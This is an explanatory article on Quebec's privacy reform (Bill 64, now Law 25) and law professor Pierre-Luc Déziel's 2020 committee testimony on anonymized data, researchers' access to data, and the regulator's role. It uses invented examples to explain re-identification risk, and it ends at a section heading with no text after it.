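# Pierre-Luc Déziel on Quebec's Bill 64 and Law 25

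## Bill 64 and Déziel's part in the debate

Bill 64 overhauled Quebec's privacy law. The government tabled it in June 2020, and the National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, adopted it in September 2021. Since then most people have called it Law 25, after its chapter number in that year's statutes. It changes the rules on how businesses and public bodies collect, use, share and destroy personal information, and it gives new powers to the provincial regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI). It drew partly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016. Pierre-Luc Déziel, a law professor at Université Laval in Quebec City, testified on the bill before a committee of the Assembly on 24 September 2020.

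Déziel has taught information technology law at Laval since August 2016, according to IID's *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile by the university's data institute. He wrote his doctorate at the Université de Montréal on privacy in the age of biosecurity. His research since then, according to IAPP's *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, deals mainly with how new technologies affect the right to privacy and the protection of personal information. He also works with data himself. CIFAR's *Pierre-Luc Déziel* lists, beside his legal articles, a 2021 protocol he wrote with three colleagues for using artificial intelligence to study polypharmacy (the use of many medicines at once). This work is relevant to his recorded testimony, the longest part of which is about researchers' access to data.

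### From tabling to force

Sonia LeBel, then the justice minister, tabled Bill 64 on 12 June 2020. Her office promised in a release, *Projet de loi 64* (Cabinet de la ministre de la Justice, 2020), to give citizens back full control of their personal information. The Assembly's Committee on Institutions heard witnesses on 22, 23, 24 and 29 September, according to the National Assembly of Québec's *Projet de loi n° 64*. Simon Jolin-Barrette replaced LeBel as the bill's sponsor on 22 September and questioned Déziel on 24 September.

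Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at the firm BLG, counts eighteen witnesses at the hearings, including herself, in *Quebec privacy Bill 64*. Several business groups wanted Quebec to coordinate with Ottawa before going ahead. According to BLG's *Summary of Special Consultations and Public Hearings on Québec's Bill 64*, a table of the testimony, the Fédération canadienne de l'entreprise indépendante argued that two sets of rules would mean two sets of paperwork for small firms. Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, told the committee not to wait, since the federal government had done nothing for years.

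Quebec's National Assembly approved Bill 64 in principle on 20 October 2020 by 120 votes to none. According to Gratton's *End of clause-by-clause consideration of Quebec privacy Bill 64*, the committee went through the bill clause by clause from February to 24 August 2021, with Éric Caire as the third minister to sponsor it. The Assembly passed the bill on 21 September 2021 by 116 votes to none, and it received assent the next day. As these votes indicate, the debate was almost entirely about what the new rules should contain rather than whether Quebec needed them.

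The new rules took effect in three steps, each on 22 September, according to the law firm Lavery's unofficial text of the amended Act. The duties to have a person in charge of privacy and to report breaches came first, in 2022, along with the new rules on giving information to researchers. Most of the rest followed in 2023. The right to portability, which lets people obtain their computerized information in a commonly used format, took effect in 2024. The Fédération canadienne de l'entreprise indépendante, which represents small businesses, had asked for a longer transition of 36 months for most provisions and 48 for the fines.

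Law 25 mainly amends two older statutes. One, from 1982, covers public bodies and access to their documents. The other is the Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector (the Private Sector Act), in force since 1994. By 2020, people had long complained that both were outdated. The Ligue des droits et libertés, a civil liberties group, noted in its brief *Consultations particulières et auditions publiques au sujet du projet de loi 64* (2020) that the CAI had called for an update to the digital world in 2011 and again in 2016. In *La protection des renseignements personnels n'est pas qu'une affaire de vie privée* (2021), Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse, welcomed the bill for updating rules from the 1980s for a time when organizations collect unprecedented volumes of data.

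The older private-sector statute applies to personal information in any form, whether written, graphic, computerized or other (section 1, reproduced in Gowling WLG's annotated guide). But the 1994 text had no rules for things that had since become routine, such as decisions made by software or the theft of a whole customer database.

### Personal, de-identified, anonymized

The Private Sector Act applies only to "personal" information, which section 2 defines as information that relates to a natural person and allows that person to be identified, directly or indirectly. De-identified information, defined in section 12, no longer identifies anyone directly but might still do so indirectly, so the Act still applies to it. Anonymized information, covered in section 23, no longer identifies anyone either way, so the Act no longer applies to it. Some witnesses in 2020 said "depersonalized" or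 "pseudonymized" where the English text of the law now has "de-identified".

A clinic's patient list might include each patient's name, health insurance number, birth date, postal code and diagnosis, all of which is personal information. If the clinic replaces the names and insurance numbers with a code, the list is de-identified, but a neighbour who knows that only one woman of 91 lives on a certain rural road could still work out which line is hers. If the clinic deletes the individual lines and keeps only the number of patients in the whole region with each diagnosis, those totals may well be anonymized, though a total of one for a rare disease might identify somebody. It is hard to decide how sure the clinic must be that nobody can be identified, and Déziel thought the bill was too vague on this point.

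### What businesses now have to do

Under section 3.1 of the amended Private Sector Act, every business has a person in charge of protecting personal information. By default this is the person with the highest authority in the business, who can delegate the role in writing. Sections 3.5 to 3.8 cover what the Act calls confidentiality incidents: unauthorized access to personal information, its unauthorized use or disclosure, or its loss. The business must act to limit the harm and keep a register of incidents. If there is a risk of serious injury, it must also promptly notify the CAI and the people affected, though it can delay notifying those people while a notice could hamper a criminal investigation. The Ligue des droits et libertés told the committee that this exception was vague and too easy to invoke, but the adopted law includes it.

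Section 3.3 contains the general duty to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a documented study of how a project will affect the privacy of the people concerned. It applies when a business acquires, develops or overhauls an information system or an electronic service delivery system that handles personal information. Gratton told the committee that the bill set no threshold of importance, so firms would constantly be assessing trivial changes. The Bureau d'assurance du Canada, which speaks for insurers, made the same complaint and wanted the duty limited to transfers of information outside Canada. The adopted section still has no threshold, but it says that the assessment must be proportionate to the sensitivity of the information, its purpose, its quantity and distribution, and the medium that holds it. A physiotherapist who buys new booking software must still do an assessment, but it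 can be short.

Consent was a much bigger subject, with entries for at least ten of the eighteen witnesses in BLG's table. Section 14 requires consent to be clear, free and informed, and to be given for specific purposes. The 1994 text already required specific purposes. Law 25 adds that the business must request consent for each purpose, in clear and simple language. A written request must also be separate from any other information given to the person, so a line in the terms of service is not enough.

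Business witnesses found this unworkable. The Fédération des chambres de commerce du Québec asked for "blanket consent", a single consent covering several purposes, and warned that people who face constant requests stop reading them. The Conseil du patronat, the employers' council, wanted the same and, by BLG's account, said that specific consent did not exist in European law. That is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, whose definition of consent includes the word "specific". European law differs in that consent is only one of several legal grounds for using someone's data. A firm can also rely on the need to perform a contract, for example, or on a legitimate business interest, and Gratton urged Quebec to add similar grounds.

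Other witnesses, who did not represent businesses, doubted that consent protects people at all. Vincent Gautrais, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, called it a bad tool that moves the burden from the state to the individual. Therrien supported the stricter rules, but in a statement published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2020), he called it "neither realistic nor reasonable" to make everything depend on people's consent. The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, Quebec's advisory body on the ethics of science, wanted limits on what organizations may do with data regardless of what the person has agreed to. These positions were hard to reconcile with the government's presentation of the bill as giving citizens full control. The Ligue des droits et libertés was closer to the government's stated aim. It wanted people to opt in to every collection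 of their data, and it objected to the bill's exceptions to consent.

Law 25 kept consent as the general rule and did not add a general ground of legitimate interest, but it is less rigid than the business groups feared. Section 8 requires a business to tell people, when it collects their information, why it wants the information and what rights they have. Under section 8.3, anyone who provides information after that notice consents to its use for the stated purposes. Section 12 also lets a business reuse information without new consent for a compatible purpose, meaning one with a direct and relevant connection to the original. Therrien had warned that organizations might read an exception like this broadly enough to justify almost anything.

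Under section 12.1, a business that makes a decision about a person exclusively by automated processing must tell them so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must also disclose the information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must also give the person a chance to present their case to an employee who can review the decision. Quebec's consumer protection office asked why the duty should apply only to decisions made without human involvement. The Bureau d'assurance du Canada took the opposite view, because insurers automate most of their decisions. The adopted text kept the word "exclusively", so the section may not cover a loan refusal that an employee signs after looking at a computer's score.

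### The record of Déziel's testimony

BLG's table records no position of Déziel's on ordinary business consent, the general duty to assess privacy impacts or automated decisions, so his views on these subjects are unknown. His entries appear only under the definitions of anonymized and de-identified information, the exception for research, the role of the CAI and the right to be forgotten. He may not have addressed the other subjects, or BLG may have omitted what he said about them. Either way, the gap is no reason to group him with the business groups or the Ligue. CIFAR lists a 2018 article of his with "contrôle individuel" in its title, but it was published two years before the bill and can't be treated as testimony about section 14.

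The table matters because little else about Déziel's appearance is in writing. IID's *Our researcher Pierre-Luc Déziel in a parliamentary committee* gives the length of his presentation as 45 minutes, which probably includes the exchange with members, since BLG notes questions from four of them. Many witnesses also filed a brief, a written statement of their views. The National Assembly of Québec's *Briefs tabled under the order to the committee* lists 49 for the hearings, none under Déziel's name. The later papers in the National Assembly of Québec's *Documents tabled under the order to the committee*, from the clause-by-clause stage in 2021, include no brief under his name either. The authoritative record of what he said is the Assembly's video of the sitting and its Journal des débats. Beyond that, BLG's two pages appear to be the fullest account.

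The table's summary of Déziel's views is a compressed paraphrase in BLG's wording, so anyone who quotes him from it is quoting the firm. Gratton describes the table as a "high-level overview" and refers readers who want more detail to the briefs, but Déziel did not file one. The firm also had a stake in the debate. BLG (2020) names Gratton as co-leader of its privacy practice and as one of the experts who gave feedback on the bill, and Gratton's own brief made 16 recommendations.

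None of that makes the table unreliable. Its summary of Therrien on consent, which is easy to check, uses the same phrase, "neither realistic nor reasonable", as the commissioner's published statement. It also gives considerable space to the Ligue, whose views on consent were nearly the opposite of Gratton's. The table is probably a fair guide to the direction of Déziel's views but a poor one to how strongly he held them or what conditions he attached. Déziel speaks in his own words in an interview that Université Laval published shortly before a round table on privacy in January 2023, when the first provisions of Law 25 were already in force. The interview is about the adopted law in general and does not revisit what he had told the committee.

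## When information stops being personal

Once information counts as anonymized, the Private Sector Act no longer applies to it, and a business can generally sell it, publish it or train software on it. Organizations therefore have much to gain from deciding that their data is anonymous, as the Commission d'accès à l'information warned in its brief to the committee, *Projet de loi no 64, Loi modernisant des dispositions législatives* (2020).

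### The bill's two definitions

Bill 64 treated information as de-identified when it no longer allowed anyone to identify the person directly. A business could then use it without consent for study, research or statistics. The bill treated information as anonymized when it irreversibly no longer allowed anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A business that had finished with someone's information would have to destroy or anonymize it, following generally recognized best practices.

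The choice between destroying and anonymizing information was new. According to the Ligue des droits et libertés, the statute for public bodies previously required them to destroy information once it had served its purpose, while the Private Sector Act only barred businesses from using it further without consent.

The CAI found a flaw in the words "this information", which seem to make the test whether each item, taken alone, directly identifies somebody, and few items do. The CAI wanted organizations to look at everything they meant to use together, and to keep the key that links codes to names away from the people working with the data. It also wanted an explicit statement in the statute that de-identified information is personal.

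### Déziel's remedy

Déziel thought both definitions were too vague. By BLG's account, he told the committee that researchers speak more often of pseudonymized data than of anonymized data because they can often make the risk of identification very low, but data with no risk hardly exists. If he was right, almost no data would fit the bill's definition of anonymized, and a business that read "irreversibly" literally would have to destroy nearly all the data it might otherwise have anonymized.

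Déziel proposed to define the categories by the probability that someone could identify a person from the data. "Anonymized" would cover data that can no longer identify anyone and data that leaves a small risk of identification. This is more realistic than the bill's wording, but the Act would no longer cover data with a small remaining risk, so the people described in it would bear that risk without the Act's protection. BLG's summary gives no threshold for this risk and does not mention who would set one.

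Déziel pointed to Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act as a model, which in BLG's paraphrase provides "a specific threshold". The Act treats health information as identifying if it identifies someone, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances" that somebody could use it to do so, alone or with other information. Lawyers might well call that a threshold, but it sets no number, and two hospitals could apply it to the same file and disagree.

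He may have meant this standard, or BLG may have condensed a remark about the guidance that Ontario's privacy commissioner publishes. The commissioner released a guide for structured data (data in tables) in 2016 and a new version on 30 October 2025. In *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels*, Palisson (2026) considered the old version relevant in many respects but called the new one an epic failure.

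### Other answers to the same problem

The CAI agreed with Déziel about the facts. It said it was "practically impossible" to conclude that information can never again identify anyone, because technology keeps improving and organizations hold more and more data to compare it with. In its view, some kinds of information, such as location records and certain genetic data, are too distinctive to anonymize adequately.

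The CAI, however, asked the government to drop the category of anonymized information altogether and instead sharpen the definition of personal information along the lines of the GDPR. The GDPR considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Organizations could keep whatever fell outside that definition, such as aggregate figures. This approach also tolerates some risk, since an attack that nobody would pay for doesn't count. Both the CAI and Déziel therefore wanted a realistic assessment of the risk of identification rather than certainty. They disagreed mainly about whether the law needed a separate category for data that passes that assessment.

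The CAI suggested three tests that European regulators use, in case the government kept the label. It should be impossible to isolate one person in the data, to link separate datasets about the same person, or to deduce new information about someone with near certainty. Data that later failed one of these tests would become personal again.

The Ligue des droits et libertés didn't want businesses to keep anonymized data at all, partly because anonymization often fails. It cited a 2019 study by Luc Rocher and colleagues, who used a model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Few ordinary files contain that much about each person, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk in a table with three columns. The Ligue also quoted Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, who said that just three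 or four attributes can make a person unique.

The Ligue's other reason was that people give their information for one purpose, and when that purpose is over, the business would get to keep the data for purposes they may never hear about. The Ligue called this an expropriation. A probability threshold doesn't answer that complaint, because it would hold even if the risk were zero. The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie questioned a more basic premise, the division of data into personal and non-personal.

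### One file under two tests

An invented example, not taken from Déziel, illustrates the disagreement. An insurer removes the names and policy numbers from a file but keeps each customer's age, postal area, diagnosis and past claims. Someone who knows a customer's age, postal area and diagnosis wants to find her line and read her claims. If k people in the file, including her, share those three facts, a guess among their lines has a 1/k chance of being right, which is 20% when k is 5 and 5% when k is 20.

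Read strictly, the bill's "irreversible" test rejects the file in both cases, because the chance of identifying someone never reaches zero, however large the group. Under a risk threshold, the result depends on the size of the groups. If the law allowed a chance of up to 10%, a file with groups of 20 (a 5% chance) would pass and a file with groups of 5 (a 20% chance) would fail. In general, a limit of t requires at least 1/t people in every group, so a 10% limit requires at least ten.

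The insurer could fix the failing file by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands or by merging postal areas, so that more customers look alike, a result called k-anonymity. This removes detail, which is sometimes the reason for having the data. *Symposium « Anonymisation des données »* (Laville, 2024), a report on a conference at the Université de Montréal, describes the Société de transport de Laval, a bus operator that plans its service partly from a survey. The survey covers 4% of the population every five years and records individual trips. The operator needs complete individual itineraries to plan its routes, but information that locates people's homes can identify them indirectly.

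Anyone setting a numerical limit also has to decide whose risk it applies to. Suppose the insurer's file has 100 customers, in four groups of 24 and one group of 4. The average chance of a correct guess is 5% (five groups divided by 100 people), which is below a 10% limit. Yet each of the four customers in the smallest group faces a 25% chance. Déziel's idea of looking at the probability of identification could lead to either calculation, but the file meets the limit only if the average is used.

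The simple fraction can also be badly wrong. If the file includes the month of each claim and the snoop knows when the customer fell ill, a group of 20 might shrink to 2, raising the chance to 50%. And if all 20 lines matching a customer's age and postal area contain the same diagnosis, a person who knows only those two facts learns her diagnosis for certain.

The figure can also overstate the risk, because it is calculated as if the snoop already has the file, and a file on a secure server is harder to get than one on a public website. According to Laville, Khaled El Emam, a University of Ottawa professor who spoke at the conference, described the risk of re-identification as a combination of the data and its context. An organization can reduce the risk from context through security measures and contracts. If it plans to publish the data, it can reduce the risk only by changing the data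 itself.

### What the committee changed

The committee kept the category of anonymized information, against the advice of the CAI and the Ligue, but made three changes to section 23, which *Bill 64* gives in English. Information is now anonymized if it is "at all times, reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances" that the information irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A business that anonymizes information instead of destroying it must do so for "serious and legitimate purposes" (public bodies need a purpose in the public interest) and must follow criteria that the government sets by regulation.

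The amendments changed less for de-identified information. They left the definition in section 12 unchanged, including the wording that the CAI had criticized, and added a duty to take reasonable measures against re-identification. A separate change added the words "directly or indirectly" to the general definition of personal information in section 2. Déziel's complaint that the bill did not define de-identified information precisely enough therefore applies equally to Law 25.

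The new test for anonymized information uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances", which also appears in the Ontario statute Déziel had recommended. Nothing on record connects the change to his testimony. The amendments come without reasons, the phrase is common in law, and the CAI had also asked for a new test if the category was kept.

The adopted sentence is also an odd compromise. It requires a reasonable forecast, which can be wrong, but the forecast must still be that identification has become permanently impossible.

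### The 2024 regulation

The government specified the details in the ten-section *Règlement sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024), in force since 30 May 2024. The insurer in the example would have to follow the regulation's steps in order.

1. It decides what it wants the anonymized data for and checks that the purpose is serious and legitimate.
2. It puts a person with the relevant competence in charge of the process.
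3. It removes everything that identifies customers directly, then makes a preliminary analysis of the risk of re-identification.
4. It chooses techniques that match generally recognized best practices, such as merging ages into bands, along with reasonable security measures.
5. It applies them and analyses the risk again. Only this last analysis decides whether the data is anonymized.

Both analyses must consider three criteria, which closely resemble the European tests the CAI put forward in 2020. The regulation calls them individualization (nobody can isolate or distinguish a person in the data), correlation (nobody can link sets of data about the same person) and inference (nobody can deduce personal information from other available information). The CAI's inference test covered only deductions that were nearly certain. The regulation doesn't have this limit, so on paper its criterion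 is stricter. The insurer must also consider what outsiders could find elsewhere, particularly in public sources, which covers much of what the fraction 1/k leaves out.

An organization must show that the remaining risks are "very low", though the regulation expressly does not require it to demonstrate zero risk. The assessment must take into account the purpose, the nature of the information, the three criteria, other available data, and the effort, resources and know-how that re-identification would require. The regulation gives no percentage, so the insurer has to argue for itself whether a 5% risk is very low for a list of diagnoses. The answer may differ between a file it keeps in-house and one it publishes.

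The regulation is close to what Déziel asked for in 2020 on his main point, because data with a small remaining risk can count as anonymized. It also sets duties that apply after anonymization, which are missing from BLG's account of his proposal. The insurer must update its analysis periodically, at intervals that depend on the remaining risk, and consider new technology that could help someone re-identify a customer. Data that fails the updated analysis no longer counts as anonymized. Since 1 January 2025, the insurer must also keep a register that describes the information it has anonymized, the purposes, the techniques and security measures, and the dates of its analyses.

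### What businesses still cannot tell

Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, argued at the 2024 conference that the draft regulation contradicted the statute, because Law 25 requires an irreversible result and the draft accepted a low risk. In Laville's summary, the draft in effect corrected the law, because irreversibility is impossible to achieve. The final version kept the same approach, although a regulation normally can't relax the statute that authorizes it. The government has a reasonable defence, since the words "reasonably foreseeable" already make the statutory test a matter of judgement. But the statute also contains the word "irreversibly", and somebody whose data leaked could base a legal claim on it.

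Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, describes the criteria for anonymization as insufficiently defined in the abridged version of its five-year report, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026). It asks the government to clarify how the regulation's standard fits with the statutes and to add either a method for assessing risk or a scale of risk levels. A scale would bring Quebec nearer to the measurable threshold that Déziel had in mind. Jean-François Roberge, the minister responsible for privacy, tabled the report on 11 June 2026, according to the Commission's *Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026* (2026).

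Until then, businesses face the uncertainty. In *Anonymiser des données*, a note for clients of the law firm Lavery, Helli (2025) warns that businesses risk financial penalties, lawsuits and damage to their reputation if they anonymize data badly. A cautious business may destroy data it could lawfully have kept.

It is also unclear when the regulation applies. Section 23 treats anonymization as an alternative to destroying information that has served its purpose. The rules do not explicitly cover a business that wants to anonymize a copy of its customer file while still using the original. The CAI wants the rules to apply at every stage. It also wants the government to be able to rule out anonymization for certain types of information and to forbid organizations to disseminate anonymized data, because they lose control of the data once they pass it on.

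The CAI also now considers identification too narrow a basis for defining personal information. It recommends replacing it with a broader criterion or adding others, which would change what the calculation measures. In 2020, it had explained that a company can single out a person, follow her, profile her and make decisions that affect her without ever learning who she is. If the probability of putting a name to her record is tiny, the Act would no longer cover the data under a test like Déziel's, even while the company kept targeting her.

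## Researchers' access to data without consent

Researchers who need to follow the same people from one file to another, for instance from a hospital's records to a pharmacy's, often can't use anonymized data. They need personal information, and asking everyone for consent may be impossible. The Private Sector Act has always had a research exception for such cases. Law 25 replaced it with a new one, which Déziel criticized.

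### From the CAI's permission to a private agreement

The old section 21 required researchers to get permission from the Commission d’accès à l’information (CAI) to access personal information without consent. The CAI could grant it if it considered that the intended use was not frivolous, the research needed information in a form that identified people, and the information would remain confidential. It set the conditions and duration of the permission, and could revoke it if a researcher broke the conditions. The CAI reproduces the old section beside the new one in its *Loi sur la protection des renseignements personnels dans le secteur privé* (2023).

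The procedure was laborious. According to a CAI presentation cited by the Ligue des droits et libertés, an analyst read the file, checked with the organizations holding the data that it was available and accurate, and wrote a report. The report went to a director and then to a commissioner, who could require a meeting with the researcher before deciding. Even after a favourable decision, the organizations could refuse to hand over the data. Demand was also growing quickly, with research files up 159% according to the CAI's 2018–2019 annual report, which the Ligue's brief cites.

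Since 22 September 2022, the business that holds the data has made the decision. The researcher applies to it in writing and encloses a detailed presentation of the research activities. The application must name everyone else the researcher has asked for similar data for the same study, describe any technologies that will process the data, and include the decision of a research ethics committee if there is one. It must also give reasons for thinking that the disclosure meets five conditions. The business may disclose the information only if a privacy impact assessment concludes that:

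1. the research can achieve its objective only with information that identifies people;
2. it is unreasonable to require the researcher to obtain their consent;
3. the objective outweighs the effect on their privacy, with regard to the public interest;
4. the researcher will use the information in a way that keeps it confidential; and
5. the business will hand over only the necessary information.

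The business and the researcher then sign an agreement. Only people who need the information for their work and have signed a confidentiality undertaking may see it. The researcher may not use it for purposes outside the presentation, match it with a file that the presentation does not mention, or publish it in a form that identifies anyone. The agreement also sets security measures and a retention period. It takes effect 30 days after the CAI receives a copy.

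The CAI does not have to approve the agreement. Section 21 allows the business to disclose the data but does not require it to, and sets no deadline for an answer. Public bodies follow a parallel rule in their own statute.

### Why Déziel expected new delays

Witnesses at the hearings agreed that the old procedure was slow. Even the Ligue des droits et libertés, which wanted to keep the requirement for CAI approval, accepted that the complaints about delays were well founded. Karl Delwaide and Antoine Aylwin, lawyers at the firm Fasken, told the committee that the bill was an improvement because researchers would no longer need the CAI's authorization.

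According to BLG, Déziel disagreed that the bill would limit the delays. He argued that it shifted the work of interpreting the law onto researchers, who lack the expertise, and would make a standard interpretation harder to reach. Researchers could not predict how the law would apply to them, he said, and this uncertainty would cause further delays.

The adopted text supports part of this argument. Researchers must now argue, for example, that the public interest outweighs people's privacy, which is more a legal judgement than a scientific one. But the organization that holds the data makes the final decision, and some of these organizations have lawyers. Déziel's point about divergent readings is therefore stronger than his point about expertise. Suppose a study needs records from five organizations and each is 90% likely to accept. If they decide independently, the chance that all five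 accept is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Organizations could also refuse under the old rule, but they would all have had the same CAI ruling to consider.

Kablan, Oulaï and Mignault (2023), in *L'évaluation des facteurs relatifs à la vie privée*, applied the Act's duty to assess privacy impacts to an imaginary personal finance app. They found that the Act gives too little guidance on how to do the assessment, including what a report should contain, how long it stays valid and what makes it acceptable. In their view, Quebec's minimal approach gives businesses some flexibility but adds to uncertainty. The GDPR, by contrast, requires every assessment to describe the planned processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and address the risks to the people concerned.

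Kablan and his co-authors expressly left section 21 aside, so their article supports Déziel only by analogy. The article is a legal analysis and does not measure how long assessments take. Section 21 is also more specific than the general duty, because it at least lists the five conclusions an assessment must reach.

More direct support comes from people who had to work with the new rules. Quebec's public research funds (the Fonds de recherche du Québec) and the province's chief scientist described the implementation of Law 25 as difficult in *Mémoire sur le projet de loi 3* (2023), their brief on a later health information bill. They wrote it less than five months after the research rules took effect. They asked the government to consider researchers' limited capacity to analyse the law of other countries when data leaves Quebec, and to rely more on the expertise of the organization responsible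 for the data. That is close to Déziel's worry, though the funds speak for researchers and have an interest in easier access.

### Programmes, training and audits

Quebec's rules controlled researchers' access to data separately for each protocol, the detailed plan of a single study. Déziel wanted to change what researchers ask permission for. According to BLG's summary, he told the committee that methodologies had to be so specific that researchers already needed data to write them.

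Under Déziel's alternative, researchers would apply with a research programme, a line of inquiry broader than a single project. They would first take training in handling personal information, and their experience and recognition by peers would also count. Those who qualified could get data for multiple projects. Databases would have strict identification systems to keep everyone else out. An auditor would regularly check how the researchers used the data, and Déziel suggested the CAI for this role if it received the resources.

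He also objected that the fifth condition limits researchers to "necessary" information. He preferred "pertinence", or relevance, because researchers are investigating something unknown and cannot say in advance exactly how they will use the data. He added that their interests differ from those of businesses and public bodies, so the law should not simply apply the same rules to them. He also wanted the CAI's mission to include the advancement of research and scientific progress. He said that people often accuse the CAI of being overprotective and that a broader mission would help it strike a better balance.

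BLG reports that Déziel said Ontario already gives specific researchers a global authorization, but its summary does not name the scheme. Ontario's health privacy statute requires an ethics board to approve a researcher's plan. It also allows designated organizations to collect health information and open it to other researchers under set conditions. One is ICES, a research institute whose repository provides direct, real-time access to data, according to the Fonds de recherche du Québec. Déziel probably meant ICES or the designation system behind it. If so, the comparison is loose, because Ontario designates organizations and he was proposing to accredit individuals.

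The CAI asked the committee to adopt a model similar to Ontario's. It had already recommended in 2016 that Quebec drop prior authorization, and it now wanted the law to designate a few research organizations to hold data under strict rules and give researchers access to it. Montréal InVivo (2021), which represents the life sciences sector, later made a similar proposal under which only health institutions that passed an audit could link data. It traced this approach to Scotland's Data Safe Havens. Both proposals would spare researchers some of the repeated work that Déziel complained about. They are also easier to supervise than his, since an institution has permanent staff, servers and procedures that an auditor can inspect.

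### One missing variable

An invented example shows how the three systems differ. It is set in 2023, when the general rules of Law 25 still applied to hospitals. A team has a hospital's discharge records and wants to know why some patients return within 30 days. Halfway through the analysis, the team finds signs that many of those who returned had never collected their prescriptions. It now needs the patients' pharmacy records, which it did not mention in its application.

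Under the old rule, the team would have to go back to the CAI and wait in the queue again. But an analyst, a director and a commissioner, who regularly decide such questions, would consider whether the study needs the extra records.

Under Law 25, the team's agreement with the hospital forbids it to match the discharge records with a file that its presentation did not mention. The team must revise that agreement and apply separately to whoever holds the pharmacy records, which also requires an assessment and an agreement. Each agreement would presumably have to wait 30 days after reaching the CAI. The team would therefore wait 30 days if both agreements arrive on the same day, or at least 60 if the second holder signs only once the hospital's revised agreement is in force, plus the time the two organizations take to decide. The team could have avoided some of this by listing pharmacy records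 at the start, but a team that lists everything it might need will struggle to show that each item is necessary.

Under Déziel's scheme, the team would already have authorization for a programme on hospital readmissions. Pharmacy records are plainly relevant to it, so the team could get them from a database that checks its credentials and carry on working. If an auditor reviewed the decision a year later and disagreed, the team might lose its access, but it would already have seen which patients take drugs for HIV or psychosis.

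### The case for prior approval

That last risk is the main reason to approve access beforehand. The Ligue des droits et libertés described the bill as a move from authorization to self-regulation. It complained that applicants only had to offer reasons that could support their case, and that review by an ethics committee seemed optional. It wanted the CAI to keep control and be the single point of contact for all requests, with a simpler process and more staff and money. Under its proposal, the CAI would approve research only if it caused no harm to the people concerned and was clearly in the public interest.

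This would deal with divergent readings at least as well as Déziel's scheme, since one body would interpret the law for everyone. It would help the readmissions team much less, because the team would still need a new decision whenever its analysis changed unexpectedly.

The final text of Law 25 contains small concessions to both sides. The third condition now refers to the public interest, which the CAI had found missing from the bill, but section 21 still does not require ethics review. Researchers must now provide a "detailed presentation of research activities" instead of the protocol required by the bill. They might be able to describe a whole programme in this presentation, but they still could not use the data for purposes or matches that it does not mention, so a general description might not cover much.

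Déziel's proposal to accredit researchers partly by reputation could disadvantage newcomers. A professor with many publications would qualify easily, but a doctoral student with a better idea might not, and would then struggle to build a reputation without data. Scientific standing is also a poor measure of data security, because peers mostly judge a team's results, not how it stores its files. Training and audits address security directly, so the scheme would probably be fairer, and no less safe, if it relied on them alone.

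Replacing necessity with pertinence, or relevance, is a bigger concession. Income, marital status, home address and psychiatric history are all relevant to whether a patient returns to hospital, so a relevance test would exclude almost nothing in the example. It would weaken data minimization, the principle that organizations should take no more personal information than they need, because that principle is meant to exclude data that is relevant but unnecessary.

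Déziel was right that necessity is hard to prove at the start of exploratory work, but a milder change would solve part of the problem. The Fonds de recherche du Québec proposed in 2023 that researchers should be able to find out where data is, and whether there is enough of it at sufficient quality, without going through the full access process. This would make it easier to write a precise protocol, but it would not have helped the readmissions team, which discovered what it needed only by analysing the records.

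A research mission could also conflict with the CAI's role as auditor. The CAI would have to promote research while penalizing researchers who misuse data, and pressure to show scientific progress might make it lenient. But a regulator concerned only with privacy may give too little weight to what is lost when studies don't happen. The third condition already requires whoever does the assessment to weigh that loss, so some of the balance Déziel wanted is possible without changing the CAI's mission.

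### The health information law

Quebec has since passed a separate law on health data. The government tabled a first bill in December 2021, promising in *Projet de loi sur les renseignements de santé et de services sociaux* to simplify access for authorized research projects. That bill lapsed, but the Assembly adopted a revised version, Bill 3, in 2023, and the law took effect in July 2024. According to Montréal InVivo's *Analyse comparative nationale et internationale* (2023), it provides for a research access centre inspired by similar bodies elsewhere in Canada and abroad.

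Bill 3 also distinguished researchers attached to a public health institution from all others. Attached researchers would apply to their own institution, and the Fonds de recherche du Québec understood the bill to mean that a patient's right to refuse access would not apply to them. A specialized access centre and easier access for researchers with a recognized status are both closer to what Déziel had proposed. But the status depended on where a researcher worked, not on training or reputation, and Bill 3 still required an agreement for the research project.

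The funds supported the bill but found it too cumbersome. They wanted attached researchers to give a simple undertaking instead of negotiating an agreement, and a deadline for answers to all researchers. They also asked that the head of a researcher's institution be able to order audits of research ethics and scientific integrity. Déziel had preferred audits by the CAI, which would be more independent of the researchers it checks.

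Others worried that the bill already went too far. According to the law firm Dentons, the Commission d’accès à l’information (CAI) feared that it would let health information circulate in ways that harm privacy and professional secrecy. The Ligue des droits et libertés (2023) considered stronger protection crucial given the growth of artificial intelligence and data-based businesses. The CAI did not oppose easier access in itself, and in its brief on the bill (2023) it returned to the idea of recognizing the special role of research organizations to simplify the process.

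Law 25's general rules still apply outside the health system, and institutions have been writing their own procedures for them. ENAP, Quebec's school of public administration, issued a directive setting up a process for researchers' requests. ITHQ, the province's tourism and hotel school, adopted its 18-page *Procédure sur l’utilisation et la communication sans consentement de renseignements personnels* (2025) three years after the rules took effect. Such procedures may make each institution more predictable, but a researcher who needs data from several institutions has to learn several procedures. Déziel warned about roughly this kind of fragmentation, although it does not prove that researchers now wait longer than they did for the CAI.

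## The regulator's powers, search results and his later verdict

Under Law 25, the CAI no longer approves research in advance, but it has much stronger powers over businesses that break the rules. Déziel supported these powers in 2020 and told the committee that the CAI would need more resources to use them.

### Two kinds of sanction

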